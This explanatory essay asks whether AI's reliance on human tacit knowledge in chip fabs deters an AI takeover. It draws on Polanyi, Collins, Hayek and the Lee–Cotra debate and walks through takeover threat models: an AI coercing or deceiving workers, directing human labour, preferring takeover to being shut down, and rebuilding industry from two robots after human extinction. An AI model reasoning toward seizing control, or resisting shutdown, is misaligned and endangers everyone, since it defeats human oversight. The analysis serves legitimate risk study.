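# Tacit knowledge, AI's dependence on human workers, and the deterrent to AI takeover

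## Tacit knowledge and why it might deter a takeover

Tacit knowledge is skill or understanding that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully put into words. Philosophers, sociologists and economists use the idea to explain why a laboratory or a factory is hard to copy. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use it too. AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. Some writers think this gives an AI system a reason not to seize control, because it could take the machines and still lose the unwritten skill needed to keep those supplies coming. That reason is called the tacit-knowledge deterrent. Other writers think machines will soon acquire the skill, or that AI's need for it never protected anyone.

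Dan Wang's *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)* divides technology into tools, explicit instructions and "process knowledge". An army that captured a computer chip factory (a fab) intact, but without its staff, would have only the tools and instructions. It wouldn't know how to store the wafers, how to enter the clean room, how much current to use at each stage, or countless other things that staff learn on the job. Wang compares this to giving a novice cook a fine kitchen and a very detailed recipe, and says we shouldn't expect a great dish. British Progress' *Is AI the new breadwinner?* likewise attributes improvements in yield, the share of chips in a production run that work, to the tacit knowledge of process engineers.

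Captors would get only limited help from the firms that built the machines. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, the economist Michael Piore draws on many years of watching factories install new equipment. The engineers who designed a machine, or the vendor who sold it, usually get it running and so are its first operators. Over time they hand it to workers with less formal training, who come to understand it differently from its designers and have great trouble explaining what they do. These workers often alter the machine or the way they work with the people around it. Piore cites the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where productivity rose by about two percent a year for 15 years without new capital investment. Captors who brought back the original engineers would probably have to repeat much of that process.

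### Knowing more than one can tell

The best-known statement of the idea, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from *The Tacit Dimension* by Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. He had already worked out the details in a physics journal article, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), which begins with cycling and swimming. A cyclist can stay upright with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she does it.

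Polanyi explains tacit knowledge in terms of attention. People attend to a whole performance while relying on its parts, and they cannot rely on a part while attending to it. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Recognition works similarly. Most people can pick out a familiar face at a glance, yet almost any description they give of it would fit millions of others. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but the lists are useless until the students have practised applying them at the bedside.

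Experiments also supported this. In work that Polanyi cites, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but gave wrong answers when asked which ones they were. In a related experiment, some subjects worked out what triggered the shock and then deliberately avoided it. So knowledge that is tacit today can later become explicit.

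People can teach skills that they cannot fully describe. Polanyi argues that instruction always leaves a gap, which the pupil closes by intelligent effort. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, but the learner must still find the knack of combining them. This claim concerns only what a teacher can tell, and it leaves open whether a machine could close the same gap by practising.

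In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps it from becoming explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been, because people keep secrets or don't realise that a newcomer lacks some piece of information. Collins's first study, in the early 1970s, looked at scientists learning to build a new type of laser. Collins later recognised in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that much of the know-how involved was of this kind, even though the scientists could get it only by spending time with someone who had it.

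Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge lies in the practice of a community, which Collins illustrates with a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but Collins thinks they can't judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable, because the people who make and eat bread set that standard.

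Collins says that the three usually occur together in real jobs, and that they feel alike to someone who lacks them. Chip-making involves such a mixture. In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng imagines a tool that runs slightly hotter than its specification, so the morning shift adjusts a setting to compensate. Workers could record that adjustment in one line of a logbook. The same post describes an experienced engineer who looks at a pattern of defects and just knows what went wrong. This skill is much closer to Polanyi's bedside diagnosis, and a logbook entry would not pass it on.

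### What text, video and practice could capture

Text can in principle capture relational knowledge, but often nobody writes it down. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, return to a case in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they declined to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and partly because of its style. Experts form judgements like these largely in conversation within closed groups, which language models, in Collins and Thorne's words, "cannot or do not currently access". The difference between "cannot" and "do not currently" matters, because if the models merely lack access, recording the experts' conversations would help a great deal.

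Video adds the order and timing of what people do, including adjustments they would never think to mention. It reveals little about force or touch, since a recording shows where a technician's hands go but not how hard they press. A robot would probably need to practice to acquire somatic skills, and because its body differs from a human body, it would have to learn its own version of them.

Writers disagree about whether anyone could ever write such a skill down. Collins holds that the physics of cycling is explicable in principle, but that people can't compute fast enough to use the rules while riding. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues instead that the variables in a skilled performance act on each other continuously, so the performance can't be broken into written rules even in principle, however long the list.

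This disagreement matters less than it seems to for the question of AI's dependence on people, because a machine that learns by practice doesn't need the rules. Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who has the file of weights can copy it. If codification means turning expertise into a form that people or machines can store and copy, then it includes training a neural network as well as writing, and it might be possible even for a skill that nobody can describe.

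Collective knowledge is the hardest case, but Collins's position on it has softened in a way that makes the barrier a matter of degree. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins wrote that people could not make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning by small steps from what they already know. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) finds that neural networks come much closer to human socialisation than older, rule-based AI did, because they pick up language from a society's own use of it. Collins adds that they might acquire the equivalent of early childhood socialisation if they came to understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

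Collective judgement also probably plays a smaller part in a fab than in a bakery, because a chip passes or fails its electrical tests whatever chip-makers think of it. Engineers still need shared judgement to decide which problem to chase first or whose hunch to trust. But much of the know-how in a fab appears to be relational or somatic, and Collins regards both kinds as explicable in principle. If so, the obstacles to capturing it are mostly practical. Someone has to record the work, and machines have to get enough practice at it.

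### Why conquest might pay less

The link between skill and deterrence has a precedent in the study of war. In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Stephen Brooks (1999) asked how much a conqueror could gain from an advanced economy, leaving aside the cost of the fighting and any sanctions afterwards. Peter Liberman had argued that a sufficiently ruthless occupier can still profit from conquest. Brooks looked for reasons the gains might have shrunk even where the population resists little.

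The most relevant of them concerns machines that depend on skilled workers. When wealth consisted of crops and simple industrial equipment, a victor could carry much of it home. Modern factories employ people with specialised training and long experience at a particular firm, and the factories' machines may have "greatly diminished utility when separated from the workers" who run and service them. A conqueror can move a few key individuals, as the Soviet Union did with German scientists after the Second World War, but moving a whole skilled workforce would soon become self-defeating.

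Supervision gets harder as well. An overseer can see whether a labourer is digging, but will find it much more difficult to tell whether an engineer sitting quietly is shirking or thinking, and the close monitoring that a conqueror would want tends to reduce innovation. People also stop funding risky ideas, because a conqueror cannot credibly promise not to confiscate the proceeds. Stephen Brooks also considers whether skilled people would flee, but gives this little weight because an invader who moves fast can close the borders.

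Two other points in the article also apply to chips. The first is that production has spread across countries, so an invader who captures a car-transmission plant may have no engines to go with it. A captured fab would likewise depend on machines, parts and chemicals from elsewhere. The second is that conquest is worth less now that firms can buy or build much of what their governments might once have conquered. Stephen Brooks gives the example of the United States, which has no reason to invade Canada when American companies already control so much of the Canadian economy.

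Stephen Brooks relies mainly on deduction, and claims that the gains from conquest have fallen, not vanished. The only conquest of fairly advanced economies since 1945 was the Soviet occupation of Eastern Europe. It became a growing burden on the Soviet Union, as the theory would predict, but those countries lagged so far behind the West that Brooks does not consider the case a strong test.

### The argument applied to AI

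The most explicit version of the argument for AI is the one in *The Silicon Leash*. A superintelligent system that took control by force, dnhkng argues, would lose the know-how of the fab engineers, because nobody can extract tacit knowledge from people who aren't cooperating. Even total surveillance would not reveal why an expert feels that something is wrong with a production run. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

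1. AI systems need physical production: chips, power and repairs.
2. That production needs know-how which the machines and manuals do not contain.
3. People have this know-how, and AI systems do not.
4. An AI system that seized control would lose the know-how, because the people who have it would leave, refuse, work badly or die.
5. So an AI system that needs production to continue does better by cooperating than by seizing control.

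According to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an AI system that rationally seeks to take over must, among other conditions, have incentives that favour takeover overall. The deterrent affects only that condition. It doesn't make the system less capable or improve its goals, and it wouldn't restrain a system that could achieve those goals before its chips wore out. The comparison in step 5 also depends on the value of cooperating, as it does for Stephen Brooks's would-be conquerors. If people were about to shut the system down, it would gain little by cooperating, and it might prefer takeover even if that badly damaged its supply of chips.

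However, being unable to run a captured factory could harm an AI system more than any human conqueror, as long as premises 1 to 4 hold. A state that conquers a factory it can't run has made a bad investment but survives, whereas an AI system that can't replace its hardware will eventually stop running.

Writers who expect people's know-how to matter for decades accept premises 1 to 3 and think premise 3 will stay true for a long time. The clearest illustration comes from *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between the journalist Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain, and suggests that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. He offers this as a point about timing, and an argument for deterrence also needs premise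 4.

Writers who expect AI to become independent within about ten years think premise 3 is at most temporarily true. Cotra has two replies to Lee. The first is that companies will train AI systems on the tacit knowledge of fab workers, because automating that work is profitable. The second is that AI systems may become good enough at learning in general to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The second reply also weakens premise 4, which requires a lasting loss of know-how, because a system that can rebuild that know-how would only be delayed.

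Those who think AI could take control while it still needs people can accept premises 1 to 3, but they dispute premise 4. They think an AI system would keep the workforce and threaten, pay or deceive it, so that the system would have control and could still use the workers' know-how.

Other writers reach the same conclusion about cooperation without relying on premise 3. They argue from comparative advantage. The party with a comparative advantage in a task is the one that gives up least by doing it, even if the other party does it better. An AI system that outdid people at every job could therefore still gain by leaving some work to them and trading for the results. If this is right, the AI system would have a reason to cooperate even if people lost their monopoly on know-how.

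### Takeover and extinction

How much independence an AI system needs depends on what it would do with control. The most demanding standard is self-sufficient AI, which Cotra defines as a set of AI systems, together with the physical infrastructure they run on, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. That infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots to build and maintain it all. Such systems would have to repair power plants and buildings just to keep running. To grow, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centers. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median guess is fifty years.

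The definition covers deployment as well as ability. If AI systems knew how to run every power station, but people still did the work and few robots existed, the AI systems might not survive the loss of those people. Cotra also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining humans are.

Takeover, by contrast, means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against its will, whether or not people survive. Cotra points out that an AI system would destroy itself if it killed everyone before it was self-sufficient. But she finds it plausible that AI systems could take over, and keep firm control, while they still depended on people for key physical tasks. They might even use that control to manipulate or coerce people into building what they needed to become self-sufficient.

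Whether premise 4 holds depends on this distinction. If an AI system kills everyone, the premise is automatically true because no engineers would be left to run a fab. The deterrent then depends only on whether the system still needs them and whether it cares about its own survival. If the system intends to rule over people instead, premise 4 is a claim about how they would behave under duress, and it could easily be false.

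Directed labor falls between these cases. People without specialist training do physical work by following an AI system's step-by-step instructions. Cotra describes workers wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces. Lee agrees that such a society is possible in theory, perhaps a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost, though Lee hopes that people would refuse to live that way. By then the AI system would have the know-how and would need people only for physical work. It would still have a reason to keep a workforce alive, but the skill of the engineers who once ran the fab would no longer be a reason to leave people in charge.

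## The case for decades of dependence on human know-how

Lee offers probably the simplest argument that AI will need people for a long time. In his thought experiment, the semiconductor workforce vanishes, and the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. In his debate with Cotra, he explains that thousands of people in Taiwan handle very specific things, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid one problem. He thinks the same is true throughout the economy.

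The thought experiment concerns how much this know-how is worth, not how long AI will lack it. Lee's newcomers start with only textbooks. An AI system that had spent years helping to run fabs might also have the machine settings, the fault reports and a record of every question an engineer had asked it. Lee acknowledges that by then some AI might already have the information the others need. A system planning a takeover could also wait until it had learned enough, whereas Lee's newcomers get no warning.

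In another respect, the thought experiment understates the difficulty. Lee removes one industry and leaves the rest of the economy running, so the newcomers can still order chemicals and spare parts. An AI system that had killed everyone would have to revive all the supplying industries at once.

Nobody has run such an experiment, but dnhkng offers a real comparison. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and its South Korean rival Samsung both buy their most advanced lithography machines from ASML, the only company that makes them. In 2025 TSMC reportedly had yields above 90% on its 3-nanometre chips, while Samsung's were around 50%. Samsung had been trying to catch up since 2018 or 2019 with a comparable research budget. dnhkng attributes the gap to accumulated process knowledge, though Samsung was also using a newer transistor design, which may explain part of it. Even if process knowledge explains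 the whole gap, the result is about 44% fewer working chips per wafer, and the fab still runs. A captor with no experienced staff would do worse than Samsung.

dnhkng also notes that more than 600 American employees trained in Taiwan for 12 to 18 months to prepare for TSMC's fab in Arizona. That is slow, but it suggests that willing teachers can pass on a good deal of the know-how in under two years.

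### Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge

Lee's broader argument comes from an old dispute over whether a central authority could plan an economy. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that planners would always lack "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, someone knows that a machine is idle, or that a cargo ship is about to sail half-empty. Reducing such facts to statistics loses the details that matter. Hayek concluded that society can use this knowledge only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively cooperates in it.

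Hayek also denied that a factory more or less runs itself once someone has built it. Managers with the same equipment produce at very different costs, and even a highly mechanised plant continually needs outside supplies, including roof tiles and stationery.

Much of this knowledge isn't tacit in Polanyi's sense, since a shipping clerk could easily say that a ship is half-empty. But such facts soon go out of date, so a planner would need constant reports from a great many people.

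Lee applied the argument to AI in 2023, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He thinks chess has misled people. Both players can see the whole board and the rules are simple, so a program with more computing power can look further ahead and play better. Most other work depends on knowledge of the specific subject, and knowing a lot about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. A physics student who had reached the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks wouldn't become superhuman by reading another 180, because they would mostly repeat what she already knew. To go further she would need experiments, which are slow. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light bulb filament.

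Lee therefore expected useful knowledge to stay scattered among the people and firms that have it. He expected the best AI for designing chips to come from chip companies or their partners, and thought weapons makers would be unlikely to share what they know with a rogue AI. He also thinks people won't help to develop an invention unless they understand what they are doing and why. If he is right, an AI system that seized control would lose much of these people's know-how, as the deterrent requires.

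The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Lee was criticising, told him that a smarter system would need less trial and error. It could pick designs that work under a wide range of conditions, like Lego bricks that click into place. This approach seems more promising for a new technology than for an existing fab, where an AI that seized the plant would have to use the machines already there.

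### Could AI make local knowledge portable?

The economist Daron Acemoglu sided with Hayek in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023), reading him as implying that even an all-powerful language model couldn't cope with dispersed knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI is already changing this. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream. Walmart's head office can now know this better than the shopkeeper by applying machine learning to detailed sales data. Because the system can use individual sales records, it avoids the loss of detail that Hayek objected to in statistics.

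Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each party invests more effort when it can expect a larger share of the proceeds. If a manager's know-how can't be transferred to anyone else, headquarters can't run her café without her. Headquarters' ownership of the café then gives it no more incentive to invest and gives the manager less, so the chain does better if she owns it.

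Now suppose AI makes her know-how transferable. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction of both cafés raises the value of a manager's extra effort. Let α be the fraction of that value, before the boost, that she could realise without headquarters. The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join. Leaving aside a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's incentive is λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Central ownership is therefore sure to be more efficient when

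λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager working alone could realise a fifth of the value, joint direction would have to raise that value by more than 60%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) identifies another advantage of machines. A human expert has limited hours, but a firm can use computing power to apply an AI system's tacit knowledge at scale.

These models show what follows if AI can acquire the know-how, but they don't establish that it can do so in a fab. Shops record every sale, but an engineer's reasons for distrusting a production run aren't routinely recorded.

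Hayek's argument is also limited as a case for deterrence because it concerns efficiency. Gosplan, the Soviet planning committee, did its job badly, as dnhkng recounts, but it lasted from 1921 to 1991. An AI system that valued control above efficiency might accept a lot of waste as long as it could keep enough chips running.

### How Lee's 2023 expectations have fared

In 2023, Lee suspected that AI would level off at around human performance on many tasks once it had learned what people know. This has turned out to be wrong in mathematics. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, and have helped people solve long-standing problems. Those solutions added to human knowledge, so the systems weren't limited to what people already knew.

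Lee also cited an estimate that developers might run short of good training text around 2026, and noted that early attempts to generate training data had gone badly. He wasn't sure how much this would matter, and models have evidently kept improving.

His expectation that different AIs would excel in different fields looks weaker too. Cotra points out that AIs learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time, from training on a very broad mixture of material. But that mixture could hardly include what chip companies keep secret.

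Lee's distinction between chess and the physical world has held up better. Mathematics is like chess in this respect, because a computer can check a proof without anyone building anything. Biology is a harder case for Lee, and The Yale Review credits AI with helping people solve long-standing problems there too. But Lee had always expected AI to speed up research by suggesting new approaches, though he doubted that it could make experiments unnecessary.

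He has since put more weight on that doubt. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee expects rapid progress in AI over the next decade, and his argument doesn't rely on that progress reaching a plateau. He argues that living things, wars and elections are too complex for anyone to predict reliably, however clever, so progress depends on the time and resources needed to gain real-world experience. The economics blog Noahpinion describes a world that fits this version of the argument, in which people's remaining mental advantages over machines disappear almost as soon as anyone identifies them, yet "the world remains much the same".

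### The last one percent

Lee also expects firms to automate 95% to 99% of a physical job and hire a person for the rest. A robot bolted to the factory floor may do most of a task more cheaply and reliably than a humanoid robot could, as long as someone sets a box of parts beside it. The firm then expands by adding both robots and people. If automation cut the labour needed per chip to a hundredth and output rose a hundredfold, the industry would employ as many people as before.

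These people would also have to be in many places. If AI systems need something from a mine in Chile, Lee says, someone has to be at that mine to do the work that robots can't. Others would climb telephone poles or pull cable through crawl spaces. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people might eventually be enough to sustain an AI civilisation. Lee's first guess is tens of millions, though he admits he doesn't know the number.

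This is a good argument that AI will need human bodies, but a weaker one that it will need human know-how. Anyone can carry a box of parts, and directed labor could do many of the other jobs. But Lee thinks fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks, and that people remain partly because machines break down and fixing them takes very specific knowledge. The last one percent therefore supports the tacit-knowledge deterrent only to the extent that it consists of work that requires such knowledge. An AI system trying to survive without growing would also need fewer people than Lee's expanding factories.

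### Lee's forecast and an expert panel

Lee's median estimate is that self-sufficient AI will arrive in 50 years, or about 2076. He gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never arriving.

Lee bases these numbers mostly on his reporting about delivery robots and self-driving cars, which took longer to spread than he expected, and he mentions tacit knowledge only as "one other factor". According to Cotra, he has also said that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years but not enough robot bodies to use them. So his 50 years is not an estimate of how long people will keep their monopoly on know-how, which he seems to think could end much sooner.

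A survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) also produced distant dates, but for an easier milestone. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

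Lee's median includes the chance that his milestone never arrives, while the panel's dates are conditional on its milestone arriving this century, which the panel gives an 80% chance. The panel's overall median is therefore the date by which its conditional probability reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). Halfway between the panel's 50% and 75% dates, that would be roughly 2057. This is still almost 20 years before Lee's date, as expected, since the panel's milestone leaves out mining, repairs and construction.

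However, the panel supports Lee less than the dates suggest, because its members expect the cognitive part to take decades and Lee thinks it might not. Its forecasts also became outdated quickly. The survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, included a question on METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

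### From dependence to cooperation

Lee uses these arguments to explain why AI is unlikely to take over, but doesn't claim that dependence would give it a reason to cooperate. dnhkng does claim this, and relies on a much shorter period of dependence, "at least 10-20 years". During that time, a superintelligent system would need engineers to maintain yields, as well as the suppliers behind them. ASML alone has more than 5,000 suppliers. If the system used force, the know-how would disappear and people would sabotage the fabs. If people tried to restrict AI, rival countries would build it first. dnhkng concludes that neither side can safely turn on the other and that they should make a formal agreement under which the AI system would run the economy. People who signed it would voluntarily give up much of the control that the deterrent is meant to protect.

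The essay's claims about tacit knowledge are also in tension. dnhkng says nobody can extract it from people who aren't cooperating. But to explain why AI could plan an economy when Gosplan couldn't, dnhkng says machine-learning systems at companies like Amazon and Walmart already "automate tacit knowledge through pattern recognition at scale". If such systems can learn from what people do, without interviewing them, they could presumably learn something from fab workers too. dnhkng's agreement would give the AI system 10 to 20 years to do so, with the engineers' full cooperation, and the more it learned, the less it would lose by breaking the agreement.

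## The case for independence within about ten years

Ajeya Cotra expects AI systems to stop needing people sooner than Lee or dnhkng does. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she imagines a plague that kills every human in the first quarter of 2036. She thinks the remaining AI systems could probably survive and grow for centuries, and that AI might become self-sufficient in this way within five years. In her debate with Lee, she gives a 50% chance that AI will become self-sufficient within ten years.

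The forecast depends on companies automating physical production alongside software, which Cotra says people are trying hard to do, while AI systems become much more intelligent overall.

Cotra describes the likely order of events in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026). She takes two sectors, AI research and AI production, and asks what would happen to each if people could no longer do any of the work. Farming, for example, would stop if that happened today, because tractors and combine harvesters don't run themselves. AI reaches what she calls "adequacy" in a sector when losing the people would be catastrophic for output but wouldn't quite stop it. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI systems would slow the sector more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without the people. AI becomes self-sufficient roughly when it reaches adequacy in AI production.

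In April 2026, Cotra expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years. She thought parity could follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. That puts supremacy at about 2031 and leaves roughly five years for production. Cotra argues in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that this second stage could be quick because the AI systems that came out of such research would probably need orders of magnitude less data to learn a new skill, including mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking. The remaining work would mainly be installing AI in enough places and building enough robots.

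### Two ways to get the know-how

Cotra's first reply to the tacit-knowledge objection is that companies will train AI on what fab workers know. She has in mind reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. In a fab, engineers can measure whether the chips work, which provides a natural reward.

Lee wasn't sure that anyone would make much money this way. A chipmaker would save the salaries of several thousand workers, but he asked whether the fab would run dramatically faster without them. Cotra answered that the profit would come mainly from opening more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and she expects the shortage to get worse. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but he suspected that they were hard to build in America mainly because Taiwanese expertise is hard to move there. This made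 him sceptical of large gains from automation.

That obstacle seems to support Cotra's argument as much as Lee's. If a shortage of experts limits the number of fabs, a version of their expertise that companies could copy would be extremely valuable, though it might still be very hard to produce. So the first reply convincingly explains why companies would try to produce it, and Lee accepted that they would, but it gives less reason to think they would succeed.

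The second reply is that AI systems could use textbooks and trial and error to work out whatever the training missed. This requires abilities that AI systems lacked when Cotra made her forecast. In January 2026, she listed learning on the job and flexible long-term memory among the areas where AI agents still lagged behind people. She is therefore predicting that these weaknesses will disappear, mainly because she expects AI research to be automated.

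Trial and error also takes time and materials. An AI system that relearned chipmaking after a takeover would have to finish before too many of its existing chips failed. The two replies are stronger together, because a system that companies had already trained on the common problems would have fewer left to solve by trial and error.

### The race to automate

Cotra also assumes that companies will use these abilities quickly. She expects AI companies, fabs and makers of fab equipment to race to automate once AI can handle every part of its own production, because automation would let them produce faster and more cheaply. She doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years.

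One of Cotra's reasons is that the industry is comfortable with new technology and doesn't sell a heavily regulated consumer product. Another is that AI companies are already trying to automate as much of their own research as they can, and she guesses that chip designers are doing the same. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could try to take over that part of the business. If AI takes several more years to develop the necessary abilities, companies will already be using earlier systems for much of the work and can simply replace them with the new ones. Cotra describes the speed of adoption as an open research problem.

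Lee's favourite counterexample is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. He saw them working well at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects some mixture of thin profit margins, maintenance labour and the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable. Thin margins are unlikely to hold back the automation of AI chip production, but maintenance and reliability could.

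A race to automate is also more plausible among chip designers than among quarries. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that a fab depends on many thousands of components, and that the firms that make them may have less incentive to automate. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. She expects physical work to follow the same path as mental work, from specialised programs for tasks such as arithmetic and chess to broadly trained systems. Factory machines do one job, and self-driving cars handle varied surroundings but can only drive. A robot that could learn most physical tasks would let companies automate mining, power-plant construction and repairs without a separate engineering project for each.

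This would solve Collier's problem, because it wouldn't matter that nobody had a reason to automate a particular valve supplier. But it relies on robots getting training data as broad as the text that language models learned from.

### Robot brains and robot bodies

Cotra says manufacturers already make thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots aren't very useful. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* adds that most buyers want them for research or marketing. Cotra leans towards blaming "bad brains" rather than "bad bodies", and thinks brains were also the main limit on self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make existing robots useful almost at once, and each improvement could spread to all of them.

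Lee thinks robot bodies also have a long way to go. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and human hands have a far better sense of touch. As Collier understands him, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers don't have the sensors to record the signals that guide human hands. If so, training data is in short supply as well as good bodies, and better AI alone won't fix that. Collier also mentioned the usual response, that robots can make up for poor touch with other sensors, much as self-driving cars use radar and lidar (laser ranging) to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

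Lee worries even more about durability. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. But he concedes that cheap, reliable robots with crude hands could do most tasks, even if people had to fit the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Cotra wants to know whether someone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, today's robot hands are poor because there has been little demand for good ones, and demand can change quickly. She says she would push back her dates for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

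Progress on simple chores wouldn't show that AI will be independent of human workers within ten years, though. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040.

### New technology that copies itself

Cotra can imagine AI becoming independent without taking over the existing industrial system piece by piece. Superintelligent systems in a data center might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Eventually, AI might run inside microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that replicate within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

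In that case AI would never have to learn how to run a fab, and the engineers' know-how would no longer deter a takeover because nothing important would depend on it. The AI systems would need help from laboratory workers, who have their own tacit knowledge, but only until the research succeeded.

Living things show that self-copying machinery is possible. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* compares them to a whole machine economy. Some complex organisms replicate in days, so Shulman suggests that a few months could be a conservative estimate of how long such an economy would take to copy all its components. The comparison provides little evidence about how long it would take to invent the technology.

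Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about that. Lee expects that enough smart AI would probably "figure something out", but finds it plausible that this would take decades and a different kind of technology. He notes that aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet nobody is close to building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests a way to measure such disagreements. Suppose that in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields then make in each calendar year? People who expect a fast takeoff think centuries of progress could take months, or even days. Even in what Cotra calls a slow takeoff, the world would become unrecognisable within years.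 Many sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly. Lee thinks real-world experiments set the pace, which puts him much closer to the sceptics than Cotra is.

Cotra says it is hard to justify giving this route a very low probability, but she offers no date for it. The route makes self-sufficiency within ten years somewhat more likely, but her forecast still depends mostly on the robot route.

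In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) objects to the whole idea of rapid physical change, arguing that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation would take a long time however clever the planner was. This is a serious problem for robot factories and mines, but it would matter less for microscopic machines that grew from nearby material, if anyone could make them.

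### Starting with two robots

One contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, described a scenario that uses no exotic technology and starts with far less. In it, every human dies at once, and a single AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann survives on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. The robots scavenge more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, and they build more robots from salvaged parts.

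The AI wouldn't need to make chips for a long time. Solar panels can last 30 years, and graphics chips reportedly last for decades, especially if kept cool and free of dust. Ordinary houses contain suitable chips, and data centers contain hundreds of millions more. Fingerless robots that students can build for about $20,000 can already cook a meal.

When the AI did start making chips, it could use a simpler method than today's. Electron-beam lithography draws patterns at a finer resolution than the most advanced commercial machines, and the equipment is far easier to build. But the process is very slow, so no company would use it for mass production. An AI with no competitors could accept the slow production and fill enormous warehouses with these machines.

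A critic on the forum objected that the electricity grid would fail within days and power stations would break down within weeks or months, leaving the AI no energy to build anything. The scenario's author replied that the solar panels were there for this reason. Many home panels shut off when the grid does, but a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and wire. The critic, who had overlooked the panels, then agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

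They still disagreed about computing power. The scenario works only if an AI with roughly human abilities can run on about one chip. If the first AI system able to attempt a takeover needed a whole data center, a few rooftop panels wouldn't keep it running, and the failure of the grid would again be a serious threat.

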